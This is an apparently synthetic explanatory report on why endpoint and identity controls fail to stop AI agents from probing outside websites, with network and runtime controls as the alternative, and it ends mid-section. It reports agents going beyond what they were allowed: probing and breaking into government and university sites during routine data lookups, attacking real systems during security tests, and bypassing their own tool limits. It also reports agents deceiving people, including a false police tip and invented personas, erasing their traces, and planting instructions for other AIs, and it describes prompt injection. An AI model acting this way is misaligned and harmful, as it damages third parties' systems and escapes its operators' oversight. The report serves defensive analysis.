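# Why device and identity controls do not stop AI agents from probing outside websites, and what network and runtime controls add

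## How an agent reaches a website, and what counts as probing

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command line or a function that fetches web pages. An agent with internet access may send many requests to other people's websites to answer a question, and nearly all of them can be ordinary. In September 2026, however, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported findings by the research organisation Transluce that agents had probed data providers for security flaws during routine tasks.

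Probing means sending requests to a website, without its owner's permission, to find out whether it has a security flaw. This report is concerned with outside websites, which neither the agent's user nor its operator owns or administers. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for its traffic.

Most organisations already manage their devices centrally and restrict their staff's access by identity. Device management controls the settings, installed software and security state of each endpoint, meaning the laptop, server or virtual machine on which the agent's software runs. Identity-based access policies grant or refuse access to a resource according to who or what is asking, and under which conditions. Both protect the organisation's own resources, which a probe of an outside website need not touch. The probe can be a few hundred bytes sent by a permitted program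 on a healthy machine to someone else's public site. Whether anything could stop those bytes depends on where they travel and on what each party along the way can read.

### The path of a request

A language model produces text but sends nothing over a network itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a fetch function and a web address. The software around the model, called the runtime, executes the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The model's developer controls the training, while the operator, or a vendor that sells the operator a finished agent product, controls the runtime and therefore the list of tools.

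How much of a request passes through the runtime depends on the tool. A fetch function composes the request inside the runtime, so the full address is available there before the request is sent. With a command line, the runtime passes on a command that starts a program, and the program composes the requests. One short command can start a script that sends hundreds of requests to addresses that appear nowhere in the command. A browser falls between the two, since the runtime issues an instruction to open a page or press a button and the browser then fetches scripts, images and data automatically.

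The operating system comes next. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the internet standard for web requests, describes how a client turns the host name into a numeric address, opens a connection to a port at that address, and sends the request over that connection. Programs normally do this through the operating system, which therefore has the program's identity, the numeric address and the port. Whoever administers the endpoint controls this stage.

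The traffic then crosses the operator's network, which may be an office network or a virtual one in a data centre. The operator can install a firewall there, or a forward proxy, which is a server that makes web requests on the agent's behalf and can check them first. Usually a setting on the client directs traffic to the proxy. Programs can ignore this setting, so an operator who relies on it also needs a firewall that blocks direct connections. Alternatively, the network can divert outgoing traffic to an interception proxy, which the client did not choose.

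Some agents' requests never cross the operator's office network. If a vendor hosts the agent's browser, requests to websites start in the vendor's data centre, and the operator's firewall handles only traffic between the operator and the vendor.

The systems that receive the request belong to the site's owner. Often a gateway receives it first and forwards it to the origin server, the program that produces the authoritative response. An address may map to a file, a view of a database or another program, and only the origin server needs to hold that mapping.

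### What a request contains and what encryption hides

The table lists the parts of a web request, using the example of a request to a statistics office's public site sent over an encrypted connection.

| Part | In a request for a table of unemployment rates | Readable on the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The domain name of the statistics office | Usually, while the connection is being set up |
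| Port | 443, the default for encrypted web traffic | Yes |
| Method | GET, which asks for a copy of something | No |
| Path | The part of the site and the name of the table | No |
| Parameters | Region and year, as named values after the path | No |
| Login token | None on a public page; elsewhere, a string that ties the request to an account | No |
| Content | Normally empty with GET; with POST, often the fields of a form | No |

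The encryption comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used for addresses that begin with "https". The client and server first exchange set-up messages, called the handshake, and derive keys from them. The client then sends its request encrypted with those keys. According to Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, data sent after the handshake is visible only to the two ends of the connection, although TLS does not hide its length. TLS always authenticates the server, but client authentication is optional, and a public site has little reason to ask for it.

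The host name is the exception, because a single server may host many sites and the client's opening message normally names the one it wants in plain text, where a firewall can read it. In March 2026, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) standardised a way to encrypt the name as well, so reading it this way is becoming less dependable. As Rescorla and colleagues point out, the destination may still show in unencrypted name lookups or in the numeric address, but clients can encrypt their lookups too, and many sites share an address.

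By default, a forward proxy can read no more of an encrypted request than a firewall can. The client sends the proxy a CONNECT request containing the host and port but not the path, and the proxy opens a tunnel and relays bytes in both directions without decrypting them. The proxy can read the items in the remaining rows of the table only if the operator also decrypts the traffic there, a practice called TLS inspection.

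The HTTP standard published by the RFC Editor defines an origin as the combination of scheme (http or https), host and port. Each origin has its own namespace, in which the site's owner decides what every path and parameter means. Nobody else has an authoritative list of the valid ones, and the protocol doesn't restrict a client to addresses that the site has published. According to the standard, "anyone can mint a URI" (here, a web address), whether or not anything exists at that address.

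An agent confined to the GET method can still do harm, even though the standard classes GET as "safe". The term means only that the client does not ask for any change on the server, and the server may still make one. The standard gives the example of web-editing software that puts a delete instruction in a parameter, where an ordinary GET can set it off. GET requests can also be used to test for flaws. The standard warns that an attacker can put text which a server will misread as a command into any element of a request, including the address. It describes this sort of flaw as "extremely common, in spite of being easy to prevent".

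### Browsing, scraping, probing and exploitation

Browsing means requesting what a site offers through its links, forms or documented interface. Scraping means doing this automatically and in bulk to collect data. A scraper may breach the site's terms or overload its server, and owners have good reason to object, but each request is still for material the site publishes.

Probing a website means sending it requests to learn how the server behaves when it receives something its owner did not plan for. The sender may learn this from an error message, a delay, or a page that opens when it should not. Exploitation means using a flaw to obtain or change what the owner meant to protect. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the Transluce study behind Kovacs's report, distinguishes the two. It reports a small number of probes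 against three data providers and no evidence of exploitation, but notes that exploitation cannot be ruled out because the public records are incomplete.

The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a single request can do both. For example, an agent might request a page that should require a password and receive private records. It can also be hard to tell from the requests alone whether the agent has permission, since a security tester hired by the site's owner may send exactly the same requests as an intruder.

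The purpose of a request is just as hard to determine from the request itself. People often edit a parameter in a web address, for example by changing the year from 2025 to 2024 to find last year's table. An agent that puts a malformed value in the same parameter is making the same kind of edit, but to test the server.

### Three requests for one figure

Suppose a user asks an agent for last year's unemployment rate in one region. The figure is on a public statistics site. The agent requests the page, the page arrives without its table, and two more requests follow, so that the site receives:

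1. a normal page request, with the region and the year as parameters;
2. the same request with one value altered to see whether the server mishandles it;
3. a request for an administrative page to which no public page links.

Request 1 is browsing. Request 2 is a probe of how the server handles input, and request 3 is a probe of whether it restricts access to a non-public page. All three go to the same host and port, with the same method and no login. Request 2 differs from request 1 only in one parameter value, and request 3 differs in its path. TLS encrypts both. Web clients also reuse connections, so all three requests may share one. An observer on the operator's network would then record a single encrypted connection to a statistics office, its timing, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. A successful, legitimate lookup would leave the same kind of record.

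### What a control needs in order to stop a probe

For a control to stop requests 2 and 3 and leave request 1 alone, four conditions have to hold together.

1. **Path:** the control lies on the route that the request actually takes.
2. **Visibility:** the feature that marks the probe is readable at that point.
3. **Rule:** the control has a rule that separates the probe from requests the operator wants.
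4. **Timing:** the control acts before the request leaves the systems that the operator governs.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes the path condition from Ethane, a 2007 design for centrally governed company networks. Ethane's central argument was that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point (the component that allows or blocks each request). The same holds for an agent with several tools, because a strict check inside the fetch function does not stop a request sent through the command line.

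In the statistics example, an ordinary firewall fails the visibility condition. It is on the network path and acts in time, but it can't read the altered value or the administrative path because both are encrypted. Decrypting the traffic would fix this, but the operator would still have to meet the rule condition, which I expect to be the hardest of the four in practice.

The agent filled in the region and year in request 1, so a rule against unfamiliar values would block next month's lookup along with the probe. Blocking the whole site would stop both probes, but the user would never get the figure. Similarly, Tran and colleagues argue that fixed rules without context can prevent an agent from leaking private data to an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one.

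Timing matters more for probing than for many other security problems because a probe is complete once the site receives it. When an intruder copies files out of a company over several days, an alarm on the first day still saves most of them. An analyst who reads a log of a probe the next morning can prevent the next one and help the operator explain the probe to the site's owner, but cannot stop the request that was logged.

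### How probing arises

Agents come to probe outside websites in three ways. In one, an agent probes to complete an ordinary task. The agents that Cable and colleagues studied were retrieving data and had not been given a security task. They turned to probes after normal ways of getting the data had failed. In the statistics example, requests 2 and 3 are likewise attempts to get around the missing table.

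Probing can also result from a mistake about scope, meaning which systems and actions the task authorises. An agent legitimately assigned to test one system may treat a stranger's server as part of it. Tran and colleagues list actions beyond the intended scope of a request among the risks of agents that nobody has attacked or manipulated. This may have happened in a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as calling the targets "in practice, real people and organisations", which is consistent with a mistake about scope but does not establish one.

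The remaining source of probing is bad intent, either from the person in charge of the agent or from an outsider. In misuse, the person in charge wants the probing done, like the hacker in Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites. In hijacking, the operator and the user are both innocent, and an outsider plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read while working, which is usually called prompt injection. For example, a page of economic commentary could contain a line telling any agent that reads it to test the statistics office's server.

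Requests 2 and 3 could be identical in all of these cases, so a control that examines only the request cannot tell the cases apart, and it does not need to in order to block the requests. The origin of the requests affects who will install the control and what it can rely on. An operator whose agent strays during an ordinary task, or misjudges its scope, has good reason to install controls. If the agent might be hijacked, those controls need to work independently of the model, because the planted text influences the model's decisions. This is the main reason Tran and colleagues give for moving enforcement outside the agent. A hacker who runs their own agents is also the operator and will not install any controls, which leaves the site's own defences and any limits the model's provider imposes.

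## What agents have done to outside websites

Most of the published cases of agents probing outside websites without being told to are from 2026, and most involve agents that an AI developer or a government institute was training or testing. In some cases the agent was looking up a statistic, and in others it was taking a security test and attacked a real system outside the test. The lookup tasks are closer to the work an ordinary company gives an agent, and nothing in their wording would lead an operator to expect an attack.

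### Lookups that turned into probes

Cable and colleagues found their cases in the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for anyone who submits one and reports the result. Agents had been using it since at least 6 March 2026 to reach pages they could not reach from their own environments. The researchers collected tens of thousands of these queries, including attempts to break into the sites of three public data providers.

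On 25 and 26 May, agents targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library. They tried SQL injection (sending text that a database may run as a command) and path traversal (requesting files outside the folders a server is meant to publish). On 28 May, agents targeted the interface that programs use to request data from Data USA. On 20 and 21 June, they targeted the servers behind the interactive charts of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency that publishes health statistics.

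As far as Cable and colleagues could tell, none of these probes worked, but their records leave out private scans and anything the agents sent by another route.

Because the targets, tactics and timing match, the researchers attribute the attempts on Data USA and AIHW to a large group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They don't make that link for the University of New Mexico. They also found requests from November 2025 for theme park and Thai government figures, but are less confident that the same agents sent them.

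In the earliest case that Cable and colleagues report with more confidence, from 6 March, an agent escalated as each attempt failed. It was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and first requested them directly. It then tried a service that converts web pages into text, and when that failed too, it built a more elaborate workaround. Because agents' behaviour became more aggressive between November and June, Cable and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned such habits over one or more training runs. They say the evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. A change of model or harder tasks could produce the same trend.

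### Four Australian agencies

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI describes what its agents did on Australian government websites in June, during internal training and evaluation. The table summarizes the findings for each agency, which IT-Online relays in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

| Agency | What the agents did | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
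| Services Australia | Found a way into a non-public part of its Medicare statistics service, ran commands and wrote files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through its public crime map, which supplies credentials to visitors' browsers | Application settings, job records and logs, and data about the website |
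| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system | Report settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| AIHW | Downloaded statistics through third-party services and queried chart data directly; separately tried to bypass access controls | Statistics that appear to have been public; the attempts to bypass controls failed |

The entry for AIHW fits what Cable and colleagues found from outside. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that the attempts failed, but it could examine records that the researchers could not, so the agreement between the two accounts is some evidence that the attempts did fail.

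The Medicare case was separate and had a much worse outcome. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June, two days before the attempts on AIHW. OpenAI had asked an experimental, internal-only model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the information, examined technical information and source code, and then took actions that gave it access to material the service does not publish.

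Running commands on the server and retrieving credentials goes beyond probing to exploitation. The damage was limited partly because, according to Australian officials, the portal stores aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. The same conduct on a site with personal records could have exposed them.

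The task was much like looking up a regional unemployment rate, and an operator who read it in advance would have had no reason to withhold internet access. However, the model did not have all the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. The case shows that a model can go from a routine question to a break-in, but a commercial agent might not do the same.

In the Victorian case, the agents used a key that the reporting system accepted. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, which depends on the agency's access policies. A filter that checks requests for malformed input would probably not flag a query with a working key. To flag it, a control would need information about where the agent got the key.

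### OpenAI's five categories and its notices

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then began to review its records for similar activity. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* covers the update that the company published on 25 September. OpenAI sorted the activity into five categories:

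1. **Bypassing access controls:** getting past a restriction on who may open something.
2. **Using exposed credentials:** logging in with passwords or access keys that someone had left in public view.
3. **Query or command injection:** entering text that a website or service treats as an instruction.
4. **Accessing runtime internals:** reaching the internal parts of running software, beyond the access intended for the model.
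5. **Agent spam:** posting material on other people's sites in ways that may alter their content and require cleaning up.

Exame's *Fora de controle?* (2026) defines agent spam more broadly than MeriTalk does, to include an excessive number of requests. MeriTalk's description fits OpenAI's own example, in which agents used public wiki pages as shared message boards. Fortune (2026) reports one such case, in which agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times from May to July to leave each other useful links.

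The categories cover more than probing, and the requests would look different from one category to another. Injection often puts out-of-place text in a parameter, so a control that can read the parameter might catch it. An agent's edit to a public wiki looks much like any other edit, and the wiki's owner invites the public to edit.

OpenAI had told dozens of outside organisations about such activity by 25 September. A later update put the number at more than 100 as of 26 September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). OpenAI sends a notice when a model evades security controls without authorisation or affects the availability of a service, and also when it is unsure whether data was meant to be public, so the total is not a count of break-ins. It is also provisional, because the company is still reviewing about 50 petabytes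 of records.

The sites agents accessed include those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Exame also reports a failed attempt to break into the Department of Education's site. Most of the interactions with US government sites arose from routine research. OpenAI says so many public bodies were affected because research tasks often lead models to authoritative sources. This is awkward for operators, since an official statistics site is among the first they would approve.

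Another attempt came to light on 30 September. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* reports that an AI research company found agents trying to enter a Canadian government website. The agents failed, and Canadian officials saw no sign of a compromise.

### Heavy traffic at public data sites

An agent can burden a website without getting past any restriction. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* describes a report by Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, on UNCTADstat, the statistics platform of the UN's trade and development body. Howard-Jones counted more than 16,000 scans between 13 April and 19 June, an average of over 230 a day. The agents were searching for economic statistics. When their requests to the site's data interface failed, they tried one field name after another until they found what they needed.

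Whether this was probing depends on what the agents were trying to learn. They seem to have been guessing how to phrase a valid request, not testing for a security flaw. The access keys and the information were already public, and TechRadar notes that the activity does not count as a hack. But a server may receive a similar stream of failed requests either way, and its owner has to deal with the traffic.

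The link to OpenAI is also less certain here than in the Australian cases. Howard-Jones considers it "highly likely", partly because some traffic carried labels that suggest OpenAI and partly because of a connection to a wiki that researchers had already linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing the findings and has offered the UN a briefing, but it has not confirmed that the agents were its own.

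Fortune describes a stranger example at Vanderbilt University. Agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a publicly visible log. One entry contained a user's access key. The university was not the source of the data, and its site was affected only because the agents had found a use for it.

### Anthropic's cases from tests and internal use

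OpenAI is not the only developer with such cases. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
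- getting around limits in its own fetch tool.

Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the incidents in its security tests. It has withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives outsiders little way to check Anthropic's assessment of severity.

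One case is public because the Philadelphia police disclosed it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case," claimed to recall someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

This incident shows that an agent can go badly wrong with a well-formed request, though it was not a probe, because the model was not looking for a flaw. The police want the public to use that form, and many genuine tips are anonymous. To block this one, even a control that could read the whole submission would have needed evidence that the sender was a language model with nothing to report.

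The workaround for the fetch tool raises a different problem because the tool's limits were Anthropic's own. An agent that evades them may send requests that the operator thought were blocked.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the form submissions and workarounds occurred in internal use as well as in tests. Of the settings in these disclosures, internal use is the closest to an ordinary company, where staff give an agent real work and expect it to behave properly. But an AI developer's staff may give its models unusual tasks and freedom.

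### Real targets in security tests

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden data. Because the task calls for an attack, the agent misbehaves only if it attacks something outside the simulation.

OpenAI (2026) reports that a model attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The exercise also had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain. The model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. OpenAI thinks the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

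Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed similar accidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and that all four took place in tests that Irregular had built. Irregular's test environments connect the incidents at the two developers, so the incidents are not independent evidence of how often models stray outside their tests.

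In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unusable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but it had no way to exit. It then found a stranger's machine, used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information. In Anthropic's analysis of the model's reasoning, only 1% of passages raised the possibility that the machine had an unrelated owner. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it always described the machine as part of the exercise.

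The models had false information about their own network access, but Anthropic does not fully accept that the incidents were honest mistakes. Its follow-up investigation identified biased reasoning, meaning that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, meaning that it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. If that diagnosis is right, accurate instructions about scope would prevent only some of these incidents.

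The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining 44 runs, by five other models, had none.

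These percentages are less informative than they look because AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

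Most of the serious actions were not probes of websites. An agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to read. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also placed attack code on a server it had exposed to the internet, but the set-up did not work.

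AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous security work, and had given the agents no specific instructions on how they could use the internet. OpenAI adds that the prompt did list the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. With such a list, an agent could still treat outside services as tools for reaching its target.

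AISI did run the agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and none of them tried to break out. The isolation protected AISI, but the agents still reached GitHub and its users through a connection that AISI had opened for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a wider review, similarly reports no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models did use various misconfigurations. By contrast, Exame reports that an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and exchanged messages with an outside chatbot.

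### Why these cases give no rate for ordinary companies

None of these figures shows how often a company's research agent will probe outside websites. OpenAI's count of more than 100 organisations comes without a total number of tasks or requests to compare it with. Anthropic's three incidents came from a review of more than 141,000 security-test records, according to Axios, but agents in properly isolated tests have no opportunity to attack real sites, so the low proportion doesn't show that such incidents are rare in ordinary use. AISI's test has a clear number of runs, but its agents were told to hack something and had open internet access and no cyber classifiers.

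The rate in a company could be lower, because commercial agents usually run with more safeguards than models in training. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. But the published cases come mostly from places where somebody looked. Infobae reports that the agents behind OpenAI's notices came from training and evaluation sessions, not from conversations with ChatGPT users. That is limited reassurance, because OpenAI began its review with the records of those sessions. Most companies have never searched their own agents' traffic for probes, and may not have kept the records to do it.

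Even a careful search may miss some activity. SGGP reports that the security company Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents tried to remove traces of their work after entering government sites without permission. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the developers, who choose what to disclose and how to describe it. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of its four security-test incidents, and AISI intends to arrange its own METR review. Until METR reports, outsiders must rely largely on the developers' and AISI's accounts of why the models acted as they did.

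The cases also do not directly test device management or identity-based access policies. AISI's and OpenAI's accounts of the security tests discuss internet access, classifiers, isolation and monitoring, but mention neither of those controls. AISI's agents ran in its own research environment and used a connection it had approved, so they did not have to defeat a device control before contacting third parties. This is consistent with device controls having little effect on probing. A proper test would give the same lookup tasks to agents on managed and unmanaged machines, with the same internet access, and compare what the outside websites received.

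## What device management can and cannot see

Nobody has published such a comparison, but the result is fairly predictable from how endpoint controls work. A managed company laptop usually has three of these controls. Device management checks the condition of the machine, application control decides which programs may start, and endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors what those programs do for signs of an attack. Suppose the agent in the statistics example runs on a laptop with all three and sends the normal lookup (request 1), the altered value (request 2) and the request for the administrative page (request 3).

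### The condition of the machine

Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, is typical. An administrator chooses the required settings, such as encryption, a firewall and antivirus protection, and usually a minimum operating system version so that unpatched machines fail. According to Microsoft's *Create compliance policies*, Intune checks each managed device against these requirements and reports it as compliant, non-compliant or not evaluated. When a device fails, Intune can mark it as non-compliant, lock it remotely or email its user. It can also pass the result to Conditional Access, which decides whether the device may open the company's own email and applications.

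Web requests do not affect the laptop's compliance, so it remains compliant from before request 1 to after request 3. Intune could stop the agent by locking the laptop, but neither probe changes a setting that would trigger a lock. Even the firewall check covers only how the laptop is set up. The firewall's own rules determine whether the laptop may contact the statistics office.

Device management makes it harder for an outsider to take over the laptop through a flaw in old software. It offers no similar protection against prompt injection, because a fully patched laptop will still load the planted text.

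### Which programs may start

Application control blocks any software that is not on an approved list. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts this with antivirus software, which blocks what is known to be bad and permits everything else. Application control recognises a program by attributes of its file, such as its location, its publisher's digital signature, or a cryptographic hash (a value computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does). If a program is not on the list, the product stops it from starting or, in audit mode, lets it start and logs it.

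This is useful against an agent that tries to install a hacking tool. Airlock Digital, which sells application control, demonstrates this in *Taking Control of Agentic AI Workers with a Prevention First Approach*. The company told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a PDF reader on a protected Windows machine. Codex tried several ways to run the software, and the product blocked them all. But Codex did download the installer from the maker's website, which Airlock Digital concedes is "not ideal". Like the download, requests 1, 2 and 3 need only programs that the machine already allows. Sedgewick and colleagues exclude lists of permitted network traffic from their guide.

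Approving a program is even less informative when that program runs scripts. A script is a text file of instructions that a program called an interpreter carries out. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that some products can approve individual scripts, but others can only allow or block a whole scripting language, generally by blocking its interpreter. Windows relies on interpreters to check whether a script may run. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, many third-party Python interpreters do not check, so an administrator who allows one of them implicitly allows every script it runs.

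Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* describes one exception, a setting that controls Python scripts, although the versions it lists, 2.7 and 3.0 to 3.8, are old. But even if every product could require approval for each script, that would not solve the problem. A short script that downloads from whatever address the agent gives it could send all three requests, and its file, and therefore its hash, would be the same each time.

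### Signs of an attack on the machine

EDR software records which programs start, which files they change and which connections they open. It compares these events with patterns typical of an attack, then alerts an analyst, stops the program or cuts the machine off from the network. Of the three controls, EDR comes closest to observing a probe because it records connections.

The record contains little detail, though. Microsoft's *Overview of network protection* gives a sample search of events in Defender for Endpoint, its endpoint security product, which returns the device, the time, the remote address and the program responsible. For most programs, Defender records the remote address of an encrypted connection only as a host name, which it takes from the connection's opening messages. After the agent's three requests, an analyst might therefore find that Python contacted the statistics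 office at 10:14, which is the same entry that Request 1 alone would have produced.

The larger difficulty is that the detection rules are designed to protect the machine and the company that owns it, so they look for malicious programs, stolen passwords and contact with dangerous servers. Defender, for example, blocks connections to command-and-control servers, which attackers use to send instructions to machines they have already infected. The statistics office, by contrast, has a good reputation, an approved program contacts it, and the probe does not harm the laptop. Any harm would be to the statistics office's systems.

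EDR prevents some harm to third parties. When criminals infect a laptop and use it to attack other people's systems, EDR can detect and remove the malware, which protects both the laptop's owner and the people under attack. It can't detect an agent's probe this way because the probe leaves no malware on the laptop.

A company could write its own rule to flag outgoing attacks by traffic volume, but the rule could miss small ones. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports seven probes in the University of New Mexico case and 12 further requests with exploit attempts in the Data USA case. A browser can send more requests than that to load one news page. A volume rule would have had a better chance of catching the 16,000 scans of the UN's statistics platform, but it would also flag staff who download large datasets for good reasons.

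Security practitioners disagree about how much ordinary monitoring can achieve with AI agents. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the consultant Daniel Card argues that agents are just computer programs, and that everything a program does "can be observed, detected, blocked, or responded to". He recommends traditional controls, including firewalls and EDR. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, suggests that having records is not enough: "OpenAI had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this."

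Card is right in principle. A browser holds each request in readable form before encrypting it, so software with enough access to the laptop could read the altered value in request 2. But a record of only programs and host names doesn't contain that value, so later analysis can't recover it. Korman's point applies even to a company that keeps the full text, since someone still has to write a rule that recognises the probe and acts before it is sent.

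### Agents that never touch a managed device

These controls may be able to act on an agent running on a company laptop, but many agents run elsewhere. Google's developer documentation page *হুক* ("Hooks") describes agents that run code and change files in a remote sandbox, an isolated environment away from the customer's own machines. When an employee uses an agent like this, Intune can confirm that the employee's laptop is compliant, but any probe comes from the sandbox.

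A company can create the same gap in its own cloud account. It might start a new virtual machine for each task and delete it a few minutes later. Unless the template for those machines includes the endpoint software, nothing will check them. By the time an analyst wants to examine one, it may no longer exist.

Vendors have begun to close part of this gap. *Microsoft's new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (Help Net Security, May 2026) covers the public preview of Windows 365 for Agents, which gives agents their own cloud computers. Customers manage these computers with Intune and Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. This addresses the problem of unmanaged machines and helps a company establish which agent ran where. But Intune would have no more information about requests 2 and 3 than it has on a laptop.

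An agent on a managed device can also use someone else's service to make its requests. The agents that Cable and colleagues studied reached data providers through urlquery.net. If the agent on the company laptop did this, EDR would record a connection to a security service, and the statistics office would receive the requests from that service's browser. The laptop's connection records might not contain the statistics office's name.

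Security teams are also unaware of some agents. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running in their environments, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint*. The share of agents that are unknown would be a better measure of the gap, but the figure does not give it. Microsoft is expanding its security products to recognise 60 types of agent on users' machines, up from 25, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). A company can use such an inventory to remove unapproved agents or bring them under management, but approved agents can still probe outside websites.

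### Web filters and firewalls in endpoint products

Endpoint security products can do much more than check compliance. Intune also distributes application-control policies and, according to Microsoft, can tag the programs it installs so that Windows treats them as approved. The same suite includes firewalls and web filters. A company using all of these might reasonably say that its device management blocked a website.

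Whether a product can stop a probe depends on what the product does, and products in the same suite (a set that a company buys and administers together) may do different things. Intune checks whether a laptop is compliant, while a web filter on that laptop controls whether it can connect to a given site. The filter is an egress control, meaning a restriction on outgoing traffic, whether it runs on the laptop or on a separate machine in the office. Running it on the laptop has the advantage that it goes wherever the laptop goes and can apply different rules to different programs.

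A firewall on the laptop could, for instance, stop the agent's program from contacting any address that isn't on a short list. The firewall would block all three requests or none, depending on whether the statistics office is on the list.

Defender's web filter can sometimes be more precise, depending on the program that makes the request. The table covers encrypted requests on Windows.

| Program | What a blocking rule can match | Can a rule stop request 3 and allow request 1? |
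|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | The full web address | Yes, if it lists the administrative page |
| Another browser | The host name | No |
| Any other program, such as Python | The host name | No |

Edge differs because its filter is part of the browser and has the address before encryption. But to stop request 3, the administrator would have to list the statistics office's administrative page in advance, and no public page links to it. Request 2 is even harder to stop, because the administrator would have to predict every altered value an agent might try.

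By default, the filter does not detect probes. It uses SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for rating the reputation of websites, and *Understanding SmartScreen and Network Protection* (2025) lists its targets as phishing, malware and technical-support scams, which are all threats to the visitor. SmartScreen in Edge also checks only the addresses of pages and the frames within them, not a page's background requests. Interactive charts often use background requests to fetch their data, and agents in several of the published cases were trying to get data from charts.

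Microsoft says that in other programs, Defender cannot match even the host name unless administrators turn off Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard that hides that name, and QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. A new blocking rule can also take up to two hours to reach a device. Once it does, Defender acts after the connection opens and before the program can send its request, so the filter meets the timing condition.

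### Checking an agent's actions before they run

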